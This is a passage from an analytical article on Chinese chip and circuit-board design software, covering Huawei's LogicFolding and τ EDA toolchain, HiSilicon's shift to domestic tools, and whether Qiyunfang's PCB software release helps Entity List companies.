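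Ordinary EDA tools handle such a chip badly. As 半导体产业纵横's *韬（τ）定律对EDA提出哪些新要求?* (2026) explains, the usual method assigns each block of the circuit to one layer after synthesis, then designs the layers separately with two-dimensional tools. The tools then can't move a gate to another layer, even if that would shorten its wires. A "true-3D" tool treats the whole stack as one space and can move individual gates between layers.

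Peking University announced a prototype of this kind two days after Huawei presented LogicFolding in May 2026. The prototype reduced total wire length by 30% in tests on open-source circuits. Tom's Hardware and TrendForce's *Peking Univ. Unveils EDA for Huawei LogicFolding* (2026) both took the news from the South China Morning Post, so they don't independently confirm it. The prototype is promising, but open-source test circuits are usually much simpler than a commercial processor.

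Around 1 September 2026 Diao Yanqiu (刁焱秋), the chief information officer of Huawei's semiconductor business, published a list of the Chinese tools used in Huawei's first LogicFolding chip project. The list, τ EDA V0.1, covers every stage from planning the chip's architecture to final approval, according to 紫牛新闻. The article, a report on UniVista's product launch, names only UniVista's simulator and debugger. Qiyunfang could be on the full list, but its board-design software would be an unusual entry for a chip project.

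Huawei has connected Phlexing's software with other Chinese EDA tools and tested the chain on a real chip project, according to TechNode's *Huawei connects Chinese chip-design tools in real-world project* (2026). Phlexing's chairman, He Qing (贺青), gave the update at a Huawei forum in Beijing on 24 November. The two companies have been developing process design kits together since 2024. They added 27 product functions in 2025 and 37 in 2026, and plan 30 more for 2027, as 宋 (2026) reports in *华为与行芯科技韬EDA工具链亮相，已完成芯片项目串联验证*. Neither article mentions Qiyunfang or reports whether a factory has made the chip, whether it worked, or whether any of the steps used foreign software.

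Guancha reports that HiSilicon used Chinese tools on a large scale in 26 categories in 2026, up from 17 the year before. Huawei sorts tools into three bands. Chinese products account for at least half of all use in the top band and 20% to 50% in the middle band. Foreign software may therefore still account for much of the use even where Chinese tools have made progress.

### How much does board software matter?

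Qiyunfang's release seems to matter most to companies on the Entity List, such as Huawei. Huawei makes servers and telecoms equipment, which contain circuit boards, and it cannot legally buy a new Allegro or Xpedition licence without US permission. Even a complete set of Chinese chip design tools would not solve that problem, because those tools are not made for designing circuit boards.

Huawei's plans may also make its boards harder to design. In 科创板日报's *华为黄宇：韬定律最大挑战在于EDA工具* (2026), Huang Yu (黄宇), Huawei's chief EDA scientist, described the top layer of the τ approach as linking processors into "supernodes" and connecting cabinets at higher speed. If Huawei makes up for weaker processors by connecting more of them, it will need boards that carry very fast signals cleanly.

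HiSilicon's experience also suggests how Qiyunfang could catch up. Guancha argues that the foreign giants' real advantage is decades of faults that customers found while designing difficult chips, and that a new supplier cannot buy this record. HiSilicon has tried to build a similar record through testing. Its team wrote more than 180,000 test cases from the specification of a chip-design language, then added more than 30,000 different solutions that its engineers had produced in annual exams and over 100,000 complex cases from real projects. Its partners have issued more than 5,000 software versions since September 2025, usually fixing a problem within two or three days.

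Board software could improve in the same way if Qiyunfang's reported 20,000 users do demanding work with it and tell the company about problems. It also doesn't need a process design kit from a chip factory. Board factories have manufacturing limits too, but they accept common file formats from many programs, so a Chinese supplier has a realistic chance of completely replacing the foreign product.

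Getting engineers to switch will still be difficult. Diao found that HiSilicon's design teams resisted Chinese tools at least as much as outside companies did. He compared changing a simulator to changing cars, and changing a design tool to learning another musical instrument. PCB layout software surely counts as a design tool in this sense, because engineers spend whole days placing parts and drawing tracks in it by hand.

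Sceptics could still argue that the release changed little. Most Chinese hardware companies are not on the Entity List and can buy board-design tools from Cadence and Siemens. Those on the list already had some alternatives, since UniVista sells board software and Huawei had its own schematic program by 2023. Foreign chip-design software is harder to replace. On 15 October 2026, the day after Qiyunfang launched its toolchain at WeSemiBay, Huang said at the same fair that EDA tools were the biggest challenge for Huawei's τ approach.

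Qiyunfang's experience with boards will not help much with that challenge. Both kinds of software route connections around obstacles, but a chip tool works at a vastly greater scale and depends on a factory's confidential process data. A company can often replace a faulty prototype board within weeks, while a faulty advanced chip can cost millions of dollars and cause months of delay. Tom's Hardware points out that chipmakers trust EDA tools only after thousands of designs have gone to manufacture, and Qiyunfang would be starting with none.

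The sceptics are right that Qiyunfang's software has barely changed China's ability to design advanced chips, the subject of most headlines about the launch. For circuit boards, the benefit depends on what each customer used before. If the software began as Huawei's internal tool, Huawei gained little from its release. The main beneficiaries would be smaller companies on the Entity List, which need the same kind of software but couldn't afford to write their own.
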